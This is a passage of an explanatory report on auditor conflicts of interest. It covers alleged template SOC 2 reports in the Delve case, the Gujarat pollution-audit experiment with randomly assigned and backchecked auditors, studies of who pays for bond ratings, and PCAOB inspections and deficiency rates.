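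The AICPA published a notice that it was looking into the allegations against an unnamed compliance vendor. It promised to act against any members who had broken professional standards. It also said it helps state regulators, including by referring unlicensed firms to the boards that license accountants. As of early June 2026, the notice did not include an outcome.

### A report that few people read

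The allegations are plausible partly because few people in this market benefit from a careful audit. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing departments demanding a SOC 2 report, sales teams rushing to get one, and everyone moving on once the buyer has it. DeepDelver found that quite a few large buyers never looked at the report. Others asked for proof, and the company lost several deals while it tried to produce some.

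Whether a careful audit pays for itself depends on how many buyers would reject a template report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful audit costs $15,000 more and that a software company hopes to close ten deals worth $10,000 in profit each. If 15% of buyers would reject the template, using it would lose the company $15,000 in profit on average, so the careful audit pays for itself only above that share. A company that wants to find its own weaknesses has another reason to pay more.

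An auditor who depends on a platform for referrals may have worse incentives than in an ordinary audit, because refusing to clear one client could mean losing hundreds. Contracts can increase the pressure. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns accountants about terms that make them financially dependent on a platform or limit their access to evidence.

SOC 2 audits have no standard price, because the work depends on the company and on how many of the five subjects the audit covers, so it is more useful to compare the price with the work promised. DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000 for a package that included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. Even if the rest of the package were free, $6,000 would pay for that test at only $30 an hour. According to DeepDelver, the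 company received only an automated scan.

DeepDelver also says that a director of Gradient offered to arrange both audits directly for less than $2,000. That would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work at $100 an hour, or fewer than 80 at $25 an hour. Lower wages in India could explain part of the price, but it still leaves little time for two thorough audits. The next section describes pollution audits that were also priced below the cost of the work.

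Delve advertised compliance in days instead of months, and its sales staff said it would take ten hours of a customer's time where others needed hundreds. Software can save a lot of time collecting evidence, but it cannot shorten the months that a Type 2 report has to cover, and connecting it to a customer's systems does not show whether the evidence is good enough.

According to DeepDelver, Delve's staff also said that no customer had ever failed an audit. If every company passes regardless of its security, a buyer can't learn anything about a company's security from a clean report.

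### Why licensing and peer review did not stop it

The profession knew about the problem before DeepDelver published anything. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), Terry O'Brien of the auditing firm Schellman described template reports from high-volume firms, any five of which would be identical except for the client's logo. Another practitioner, Jeff Cook, said firms that do not follow the standards should be reported to their state board. But the client, the platform and the auditor all want the report issued, and the buyer, who might complain, cannot see what the auditor did.

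Peer review is supposed to make up for this. Every three years or so, an outside reviewer examines a sample of an accounting firm's work. But unlicensed firms, and licensed ones that never enrol, do not go through it. Pawlicki says both kinds of firm violate state law if they sign these reports. The AICPA's notice left open whether the auditors in the Delve case were licensed or enrolled.

Enrolled firms could also escape notice, because a reviewer who reads only one file cannot tell that it was copied from another. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) says that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. In May 2026 the AICPA told reviewers to ask about a firm's use of platforms and whether its timelines are reasonable. If they see a higher risk, they may compare about five SOC 2 files from different partners. Work that is identical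 from client to client, without regard to each client's risks, does not meet the standards.

This should help a lot where copying is common. If half of a firm's reports are copies of one template, a random sample of five will include at least two copies 81% of the time. If only a fifth are copies, the chance falls to 26%. Reviewers must also notice a warning sign before they take the larger sample.

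The AICPA may soon rely on peer review even more. Its *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would send complaints about audit work to the firm's current or next peer review instead of to the AICPA's ethics investigators. The AICPA expects this to fix problems sooner. However, a firm can sign hundreds of reports in three years, so the change could make things worse if complaints have to wait for the next scheduled review.

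### What a reader can check

A buyer can start by checking the auditor. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points out that the AICPA has a public database of firms' peer reviews. A pass is not enough, because the reviewer may not have looked at any SOC work. SOC2Auditors advises reading the separate scope letter, which lists the types of work sampled. Some firms' results are not public, but a buyer can ask for them. IANS also suggests asking how many clients the auditor has each year and whether the auditor has a business relationship with the platform.

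Results that do not match their controls, as with the insurance, can be signs that a report was copied, as can a description that would fit any software company. Lawyers writing for Mondaq recommend checking that the report covers the systems the buyer will use and that the period is recent. The buyer should also compare the subjects claimed with the tests listed. DeepDelver describes one company that claimed all five subjects, although its auditor had tested only security.

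None of these checks would expose a well-written report with no testing behind it. Buyers would also have difficulty seeing the clearest sign of copying, because SOC 2 reports are restricted to specified readers and few buyers have two from the same auditor to compare. DeepDelver could compare hundreds only because of the leak.

A buyer can still ask for the evidence behind a few important controls, such as the latest review of who has access to customer data. This takes more time than filing the report, but the request is difficult to satisfy with a template. When buyers asked DeepDelver's company for its penetration test report, it did not have one.

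## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditor

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat were easier to check than the audits in the Delve case, where outsiders could not see whether the auditing firms had tested anything. Researchers in Gujarat could send a second team to measure the same chimneys and drains. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors chosen and paid by the industrial plants they audited with auditors assigned by lottery and paid from a common pool.

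Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the experiment is much better evidence of cause and effect than the records of factory labour audits.

### The old market for audits

Gujarat has about 5% of India's people and produces about 19% of its registered manufacturing output. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates roughly 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with the board's inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have an outside audit every year. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, take samples of air and waste water, and report to both the plant and the board.

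The court had anticipated conflicts of interest. It required qualified audit teams, which had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its reports on other plants. But the board seldom checked, and its review of the reports was mostly a formality.

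Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants that reported a payment had paid about INR 24,000 on average, or $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost roughly INR 40,000, so an auditor who charged the average price and took every sample would have lost about INR 16,000. In interviews, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as INR 10,000 to 15,000.

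Auditor shopping helps to explain how the price fell so low. The owner of a plant that pollutes too much wants a lenient auditor, so auditors gain business from a reputation for leniency. If both sides know roughly what the report will contain, sampling is a waste of money, and a lenient auditor who skips it can charge less than a careful one. The commercial pressure at Brumadinho came from one very large client, whereas in Gujarat it came from hundreds of small clients, any of which could switch auditors. Some careful auditors remained, and Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees.

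By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Manufacturers asked the High Court to scrap the audit requirement, partly because the regulator did nothing with the reports. The court refused in 2010. It told the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### How the experiment worked

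The researchers designed the new system with the board. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for an audit by a private firm. They used a lottery to put 233 in the new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about INR 24,000 on average | A central pool, INR 45,000 in year one |
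| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent backchecks of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From year two, a fee of INR 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 |

The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. They set the fee to cover the average cost of an audit plus a small margin, and more auditors volunteered than they needed. Some proposals, described in a later section, would also pay the auditors of AI developers from a pool.

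Staff from engineering colleges did the backchecks. They visited the plant unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points with the same methods. These colleges audited only the state's most polluting class of plants, so they did not compete for the auditors' clients.

Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which visits the colleges would repeat. If each of a team's 15 plants had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the team would have about a 96% chance of at least one (1 − 0.8^15). A regulator can therefore check nearly every auditor without repeating most of the audits.

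Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked plants in the old system, whose auditors had not expected it. Comparing the two systems depends on these backchecks. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants.

### Scoring an auditor's accuracy

Auditors measured pollutants in different units, so the researchers put them on a common scale. For each pollutant,

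difference = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) ÷ standard deviation of backcheck readings

They averaged the differences for six water pollutants into a water score and those for three air pollutants into an air score. The overall score is the average of the two:

overall score = (water score + air score) ÷ 2

A score of 0 means that the readings matched on average, and a negative score means that the auditor reported too little pollution.

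Take biochemical oxygen demand, which measures how much dissolved oxygen microbes use up in a sample of water. The limit was 30 mg per litre. At plants that discharged without further treatment, the backchecks averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. Suppose an auditor reports 28 and the backcheck finds 191:

(28 − 191) ÷ 203 ≈ −0.80

If the other eight readings match exactly, the water score is −0.80 ÷ 6, or about −0.13, and the overall score is about −0.07. That is close to zero, even though the auditor hid pollution at more than six times the limit. An overstated reading elsewhere could cancel the difference. The formula is better at identifying an auditor who habitually understates pollution than one who hides a single serious violation.

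In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned INR 52,500 per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000. The gap between the top and bottom rates was INR 17,500 per audit, or 262,500 for a team with 15 plants.

### What the auditors reported

The most striking results are for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of dust, soot and droplets that damages the lungs and heart. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading complies without looking suspiciously low, but backchecks found only 19% in that range.

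The results were similar, though less extreme, across all the pollutants. The 29% false-report rate is a share of pollutant readings, not of plants. The table uses the study's estimates to show what happened to readings that really were above the limit. The figures in the last two rows depend on the assumption that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

| | Old system | New system |
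|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Share of compliant reports that hid an excessive reading | 34% | 8% |

In the invented example in the first section, 26% of the weaker audit's clean reports were for organisations with a breach. The old audits in Gujarat were worse than that, and the new ones were much better but still imperfect. For particulate matter, auditors in the new system reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

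The old auditors seem to have made up at least some of their readings, which would help explain their low prices. Some low readings were probably genuine, because the auditors arranged their visits in advance and a plant could switch on its filters for the day. Something similar happened with the fire extinguishers in Karachi. But this doesn't explain the results well, because plants in the new system also knew the dates in advance and had just as much reason to prepare. It is also unlikely that so many plants would clean up to just below the limit and no further.

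A plant's pollution varies from day to day, and the auditor's reading and the backcheck were taken ten days apart, so a single mismatch proves little. Over hundreds of readings, differences caused by this variation should go in both directions. Under the old system, the auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks. The new system removed nearly 70% of this difference.

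### Auditors who worked under both systems

The lottery made the two groups of plants comparable, but not their auditors. Auditors volunteered for the new system, while plants in the old system still chose their own. The new system might have looked better only because the auditors who volunteered were more honest.

Nine of the 42 auditing firms worked in both groups of plants in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports across the two groups. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at a plant in the other group. The figure for all auditors was 15 points, so differences between the firms do not explain the result.

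The comparison also makes it unlikely that auditors became more honest because they were earning more or because they knew researchers were watching them, since either should have changed their behaviour at all their plants.

The evidence is weaker for the gap between each auditor's readings and the backchecks. The estimate within firms was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 overall, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A firm could also employ several teams, so different people may have audited the two kinds of plant. Even so, the results suggest that a regulator would gain more from changing the terms on which existing auditing firms work than from looking for honest firms.

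### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor suspects that a plant is over the limit, and can either do the work and report the result or make up a compliant reading. Four quantities matter:

- F is the profit from fees that the auditor keeps or gains by pleasing the plant, including repeat business and any side payment.
- W is the cost of the work the auditor avoids.
- p is the chance of being caught.
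- L is the loss if caught.

The two choices are worth

honest report: fee − cost of a full audit

false report: fee − cost of a full audit + F + W − p × L

The fee and the cost of a full audit appear in both lines, so they cancel. A false report pays when

F + W > p × L

Rough figures for a textile plant show how this worked in the old system. Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper travel and sampling added about INR 26,000 to an auditor's costs, so W is 26,000. A full audit cost about 40,000, so an audit without that work cost about 14,000 and left a profit of 10,000 at the average fee. This profit serves as F, the value of keeping the client for another year, which makes F + W INR 36,000. If being caught would cost a team a year's profit on 15 such plants, L is 150,000, and a false report is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 24%. The board hardly looked at the reports,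 so the actual chance was probably close to zero.

| Reform | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Lowered F, because the plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Lowered F, because the fee no longer depended on the report, and raised L, because an honest auditor had paid work to lose |
| Backchecks | Raised p |
| Accuracy pay | Raised L, because an inaccurate auditor earned less |

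Under the reforms, an auditor who skipped the sampling still saved INR 26,000. The higher fee made an honest audit affordable, but it would not have been enough by itself, because an auditor could have taken the extra money and invented the readings as before. The reforms also depended on one another. Without random assignment, for example, auditors known to be lenient would still have attracted clients, and without backchecks a plant could have paid the auditor on the side with little risk.

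Auditors reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before accuracy affected their pay, and the calculation does not fully explain why. With F at zero and p at 20%, a false report becomes unprofitable only when L exceeds INR 130,000. An honest audit of a textile plant earned about INR 5,000 in profit under the new fee, so a team that lost its place in the scheme for a year would lose only about INR 75,000. Auditors may have feared losing their certification, and with it their other clients. Or many of them may have preferred to do honest work once somebody paid for it, a preference the inequality does not include.

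### How the plants responded

The new system reduced pollution as well as making reports more accurate. In the survey after the experiment, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the estimated fall in air pollution was only 0.05 and not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, describes the result as a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence on air pollution.

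A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, including high measurements of other pollutants at the same plants.

The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth of readings, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when they found pollution above ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

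Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They call these numbers tentative, partly because their estimate of plants' clean-up spending covers only equipment.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The researchers tested the four reforms as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

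When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system. That is consistent with accuracy pay having its own effect, but the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been backchecked at one plant in the old system reported more accurately at others in that system, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check those too.

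Pollution is also unusually easy to backcheck. It is measured as a number with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement with the same equipment. In a labour audit, the second team might find that managers have unlocked the exits in the meantime, or that workers give a different answer to a stranger. Checking an auditor's view of a disputed land title would take a lawyer, and two competent lawyers might disagree. Backchecks are still possible here, but it would be harder to tell which auditor was wrong, and unfair to cut an auditor's pay over a small difference.

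The board also used its enforcement powers. About 10% of the plants that filed audits had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. In a voluntary scheme whose owner rarely expels anyone, accurate reports might not change members' behaviour.

In each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no audit report, and the new system did not significantly change this. Some of these plants had closed or said they were not eligible, but the worst polluters had the most reason to avoid an audit. The two-year experiment could not show whether auditors would eventually collude with the people who backchecked them.

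The Indian policy blog gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are better than auditors chosen by the firms they audit. The blogger called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline, though he credited the study with creating momentum for reform. The result's direction was predictable, but not its size, and the baseline is realistic because members of many certification schemes choose and pay their auditors.

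### Bond ratings and who pays

Credit ratings offer some evidence about the effect of payment alone. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The borrower, called the issuer, wants a high rating because it can then pay less interest, while an investor wants an accurate one. Agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in the early 1970s and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds while Moody's charged issuers and S&P charged investors.

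Jiang, Stanford and Xie used this change in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). They took Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark and calculated

effect of the switch = (S&P − Moody's after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's before 1974)

If the economy improved and both agencies raised their ratings equally, the difference between their ratings would not change. The study found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and that the gap disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, either because the agency could expect higher fees or because the borrower was less creditworthy. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously produce this pattern.

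The study is observational, so something else that affected only S&P around 1974 could have contributed. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, because S&P may have been too strict before, and the study had no equivalent of a backcheck to test this. Still, issuers could not choose between a lenient and a strict S&P, so the study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment.

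Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold as securities. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

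Payment by the supplier made much less difference in the factory audits described earlier, but those suppliers usually could not choose a lenient auditor, whereas plants in Gujarat could. Together, these studies suggest that payment by the audited firm does the most damage when the firm can also choose the auditor and nobody checks the auditor's work.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted much of the new system. 3ie, the non-profit that supported the evaluation, dates the reform to 23 January 2015. The new rules provided for random assignment of auditors, rechecks by academic auditors and a predetermined fee, which plants still pay. According to J-PAL, from March 2015 software assigned auditors to plants, so that neither the auditors nor the board's officials could influence the choice.

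J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the changes the state adopted as "part of those tested", and neither J-PAL nor 3ie lists accuracy pay among the adopted changes. Gujarat kept the parts that lower F and raise p in the inequality but apparently dropped the bonus that raised L. An auditor that fails a recheck could still lose its certification, but this deters auditors only if the board is willing to revoke it.

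Random assignment lasted at least five years. According to an April 2020 notice summarised in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020), the board would allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization", two months late because of the pandemic.

It is less clear whether the audits have stayed accurate. India's government auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19, on plants such as power stations and refineries. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 audit of air pollution control in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' air readings and data from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those were wrong. The auditors also measured noise only in the daytime, although the limits for day and night differ. CAG concluded that these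 gaps, and the board's failure to publish the reports, defeated the purpose of the scheme.

This is discouraging, but it does not show that the old bias came back. CAG does not say how large the mismatches were or whether the auditors' figures were too low. Measurements from different days can disagree even when nobody has misreported, and many of the other faults look like careless work or poor instructions. CAG does not report any results from the rechecks, which would be much more informative.

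The board's capacity is another concern. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the cumulative number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, from 9,251 to 30,964. The number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter, and in 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. Plants in the experiment responded to honest audit reports because they expected the board to act on them, and a board with so few staff will find that difficult.

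Later work in Gujarat tested other ways to control pollution and did not repeat the audit experiment. The same researchers tested more frequent government inspections alongside the new audits. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, inspections improved compliance modestly but at a high cost, because the board had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. In Surat, members of the team later tested an emissions market that uses continuous monitoring devices. J-PAL reports that plants in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the others. The devices' live readings do not come from an auditor who needs repeat business, but somebody still has to make sure that plants do not tamper with the devices.

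### From Gujarat to national rules

Other Indian authorities have borrowed parts of the idea. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) exempted a middle category of polluting plants from routine inspection if they submitted a yearly audit by an auditor the board picked at random. Because these audits replace routine inspections, which Gujarat kept, a false report would be harder to discover in Odisha. According to 3ie, India's National Clean Air Programme has also encouraged states to adopt Gujarat's scheme.

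The Environment Audit Rules of 2025 created a national system of registered auditors. State boards need the help, as 5,671 of their 11,562 posts were vacant, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The rules require "a random assignment method" for matching auditors with projects, according to an extract on the legal information site TaxTMI. They also forbid auditors from having other financial relationships with the plants they audit.

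The rules are weaker on payment. They leave fees to guidelines that the central government may issue later. As Mongabay India points out, they also do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create. A plant may also hire a registered auditor to check its compliance. That is harmless if the plant only wants advice, but it would be a serious problem if a regulator accepted the auditor's report as evidence.

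The government has since given these auditors a larger role. Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden* reports that amended guidelines let registered private auditors visit plants and verify that they comply with environmental rules. Plants also no longer have to renew their operating permits, which used to expire every five to 15 years. Regulators will therefore have fewer fixed occasions to check plants themselves and will probably rely more on auditors' reports. If the fee guidelines let plants negotiate fees with auditors and pay them directly, India could recreate nationally much of the market that Gujarat replaced in 2015.

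## Company accounts: what inspecting and punishing auditors has changed

Listed companies choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, much as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The United States kept this arrangement after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, but added a public body that inspects auditors and can punish them. Studies suggest that inspection makes auditors more careful, but some have still signed accounts with very little evidence.

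### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its profits for years and hiding debts in partnerships, some run by its finance chief. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from other work for it, so it could have lost both incomes by refusing to sign the accounts. TÜV SÜD was in a similar position at Brumadinho.

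Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, auditors of company accounts mostly policed themselves through peer review, which SOC 2 auditors still rely on. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett study the public inspections that replaced it. They warn that a public regulator is not obviously better, since it may be short of money, come under political pressure or grow too close to the firms it regulates.

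The new inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, follow its auditing standards and open its files to inspectors. The PCAOB can fine a firm or bar it from this work. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy. For 2026 the levy is $306 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Public companies therefore fund the inspectors collectively, but each still pays its own auditor directly.

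The Act also bars auditors from keeping an audit client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit. They can still sell the client tax advice if its audit committee approves.

The Act made a company's audit committee, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The committee consists of directors who do not work for the company or take consulting fees from it. (A later section covers the board committee that AI companies have promised under a White House accord.) The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. Congress did not introduce random assignment of auditors, a fixed fee or payment from a central pool, all of which Gujarat later tried.

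Managers have lost the formal power to choose the auditor, but they still have some influence. The PCAOB's staff interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, informal talks with management play a meaningful part in how committees judge an auditor. The chairs also valued keeping the same audit team, which may help auditors understand a complicated business. In the factory audits described earlier, however, teams with a returning member recorded slightly fewer violations.

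### What a PCAOB inspector checks

Every year, the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. It chooses which audits to review, and the firm cannot influence the choice. Inspectors read the auditor's working papers for the parts of the audit they consider riskiest and interview the people who did the work. If they still see a problem after discussing it, they send the firm a written comment, and the firm can reply before the PCAOB decides whether to include it in the report.

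The most serious findings, other than those about a firm's independence, appear in a section called Part I.A. A Part I.A deficiency means the auditor signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the accounts or the company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that a second person must approve large payments. The accounts may still be right, so in the terms used earlier, a deficiency shows an unsupported clearance but not necessarily a false one.

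Inspectors can see that an auditor never tested a number, but they usually cannot find out what the number should have been. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) explains that they have only the information the auditor kept and the company's public disclosures, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. A PCAOB inspection is therefore not a backcheck like those in Gujarat.

The KPMG report also shows why a deficiency rate is hard to interpret. Inspectors reviewed 64 of the firm's audits in 2025 and put eight, or 13%, in Part I.A. They had chosen all eight for their risk. They found no such deficiency in the 12 audits they picked at random, which suggests that KPMG's typical audit is better than the 13% implies. But even if a fifth of all KPMG audits were deficient, a random sample of only 12 would contain none about 7% of the time (0.8^12).

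The profession argues that deficiencies seldom matter to investors. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditing firms, published *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which counts one restatement (a formal correction of published accounts) among 312 audits reviewed in 2025, apparently those of the six largest firms. An article from NACD, an association of company directors, reports that from 2009 to 2022 the PCAOB found 1,451 of 4,668 inspected audits (31%) deficient, and that 37 (0.8% of those inspected) led to a major restatement.

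Inspectors review only parts of an audit and cannot open the company's books, so they have little chance of finding most errors in the accounts. The 37 restatements are therefore a minimum count of errors, and the figures do not support the conclusion in NACD's article that inspections confirm the auditors' opinions 99% of the time. A deficiency is still a poor predictor of a known error, because about 97% of the deficient audits led to no major restatement.

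The public report identifies companies only by a letter and an industry, so an investor cannot tell whether inspectors faulted a particular company's audit. The Act also keeps criticism of an audit firm's quality control confidential unless the firm fails to deal with it within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but it leaves audit committees with less information when they choose an auditor.

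### Deficiency rates up to 2025

The newest figures come from inspectors' 2025 reviews of 780 audits by 143 firms. The rates below for 2024 and 2025 are from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, and those for 2023 are from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

| Share of reviewed audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
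|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four in the US (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Big Four plus BDO and Grant Thornton | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms | 65% | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 35% | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four matter most to investors because they audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market. Their deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. The PCAOB blamed the rise on the pandemic and attributed the improvement in 2024 to more in-person work, better training and closer supervision.

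George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, doubts that better auditing explains the fall in 2025. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%, if the earlier trend had continued. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, and Kramer puts the chance that luck alone explains the last fall at about one in 6,000. However, the inspectors may have chosen a different mix of audits, and the PCAOB warns against comparing years.

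Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board, or possibly the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed. The Act gives a firm 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board and, once the report is final, another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The 2024 reports on the Big Four all carried the same date, but for 2025, KPMG's and Deloitte's were dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. He admits that his explanation is speculative because the Act keeps the process secret.

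The largest fall, from 52% to 18%, was among mid-sized American firms, which have much less political influence than the Big Four. A general loosening of inspections could explain that, but favours to the biggest firms cannot. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly. Outside the United States, the international forum of audit regulators also reported a small increase in findings for 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The cause of the fall is therefore probably specific to the United States, but it could be better auditing, softer inspection or both. The drafts that inspectors wrote before the firms replied would largely show which, and audit committees can ask their auditors for them.

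### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB is weaker than it was two years ago. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

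Punishment of auditors has fallen faster than the budget. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports that the PCAOB and the SEC brought 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, and that penalties fell by 66% to $17.9 million. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* reports that the PCAOB completed 28 cases over audits in 2025 before its previous chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July, and five afterwards.

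The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessments to identify risky clients. He told an advisory group that this could allow them to inspect more audits (reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026)). He also plans to focus less on individual files and more on firms' quality-control systems (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). A good system could improve thousands of audits that inspectors never open. But quality control is mostly procedures and records, and the Delve case showed how easily a company can adopt a procedure that nobody follows. Inspectors would still need to read enough files to check whether the system works.

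The new five-year strategy also aims enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it could weaken deterrence. An auditor who skips the work may cause no visible loss for years if the client is honest, so waiting for damage lowers the auditor's chance of being caught.

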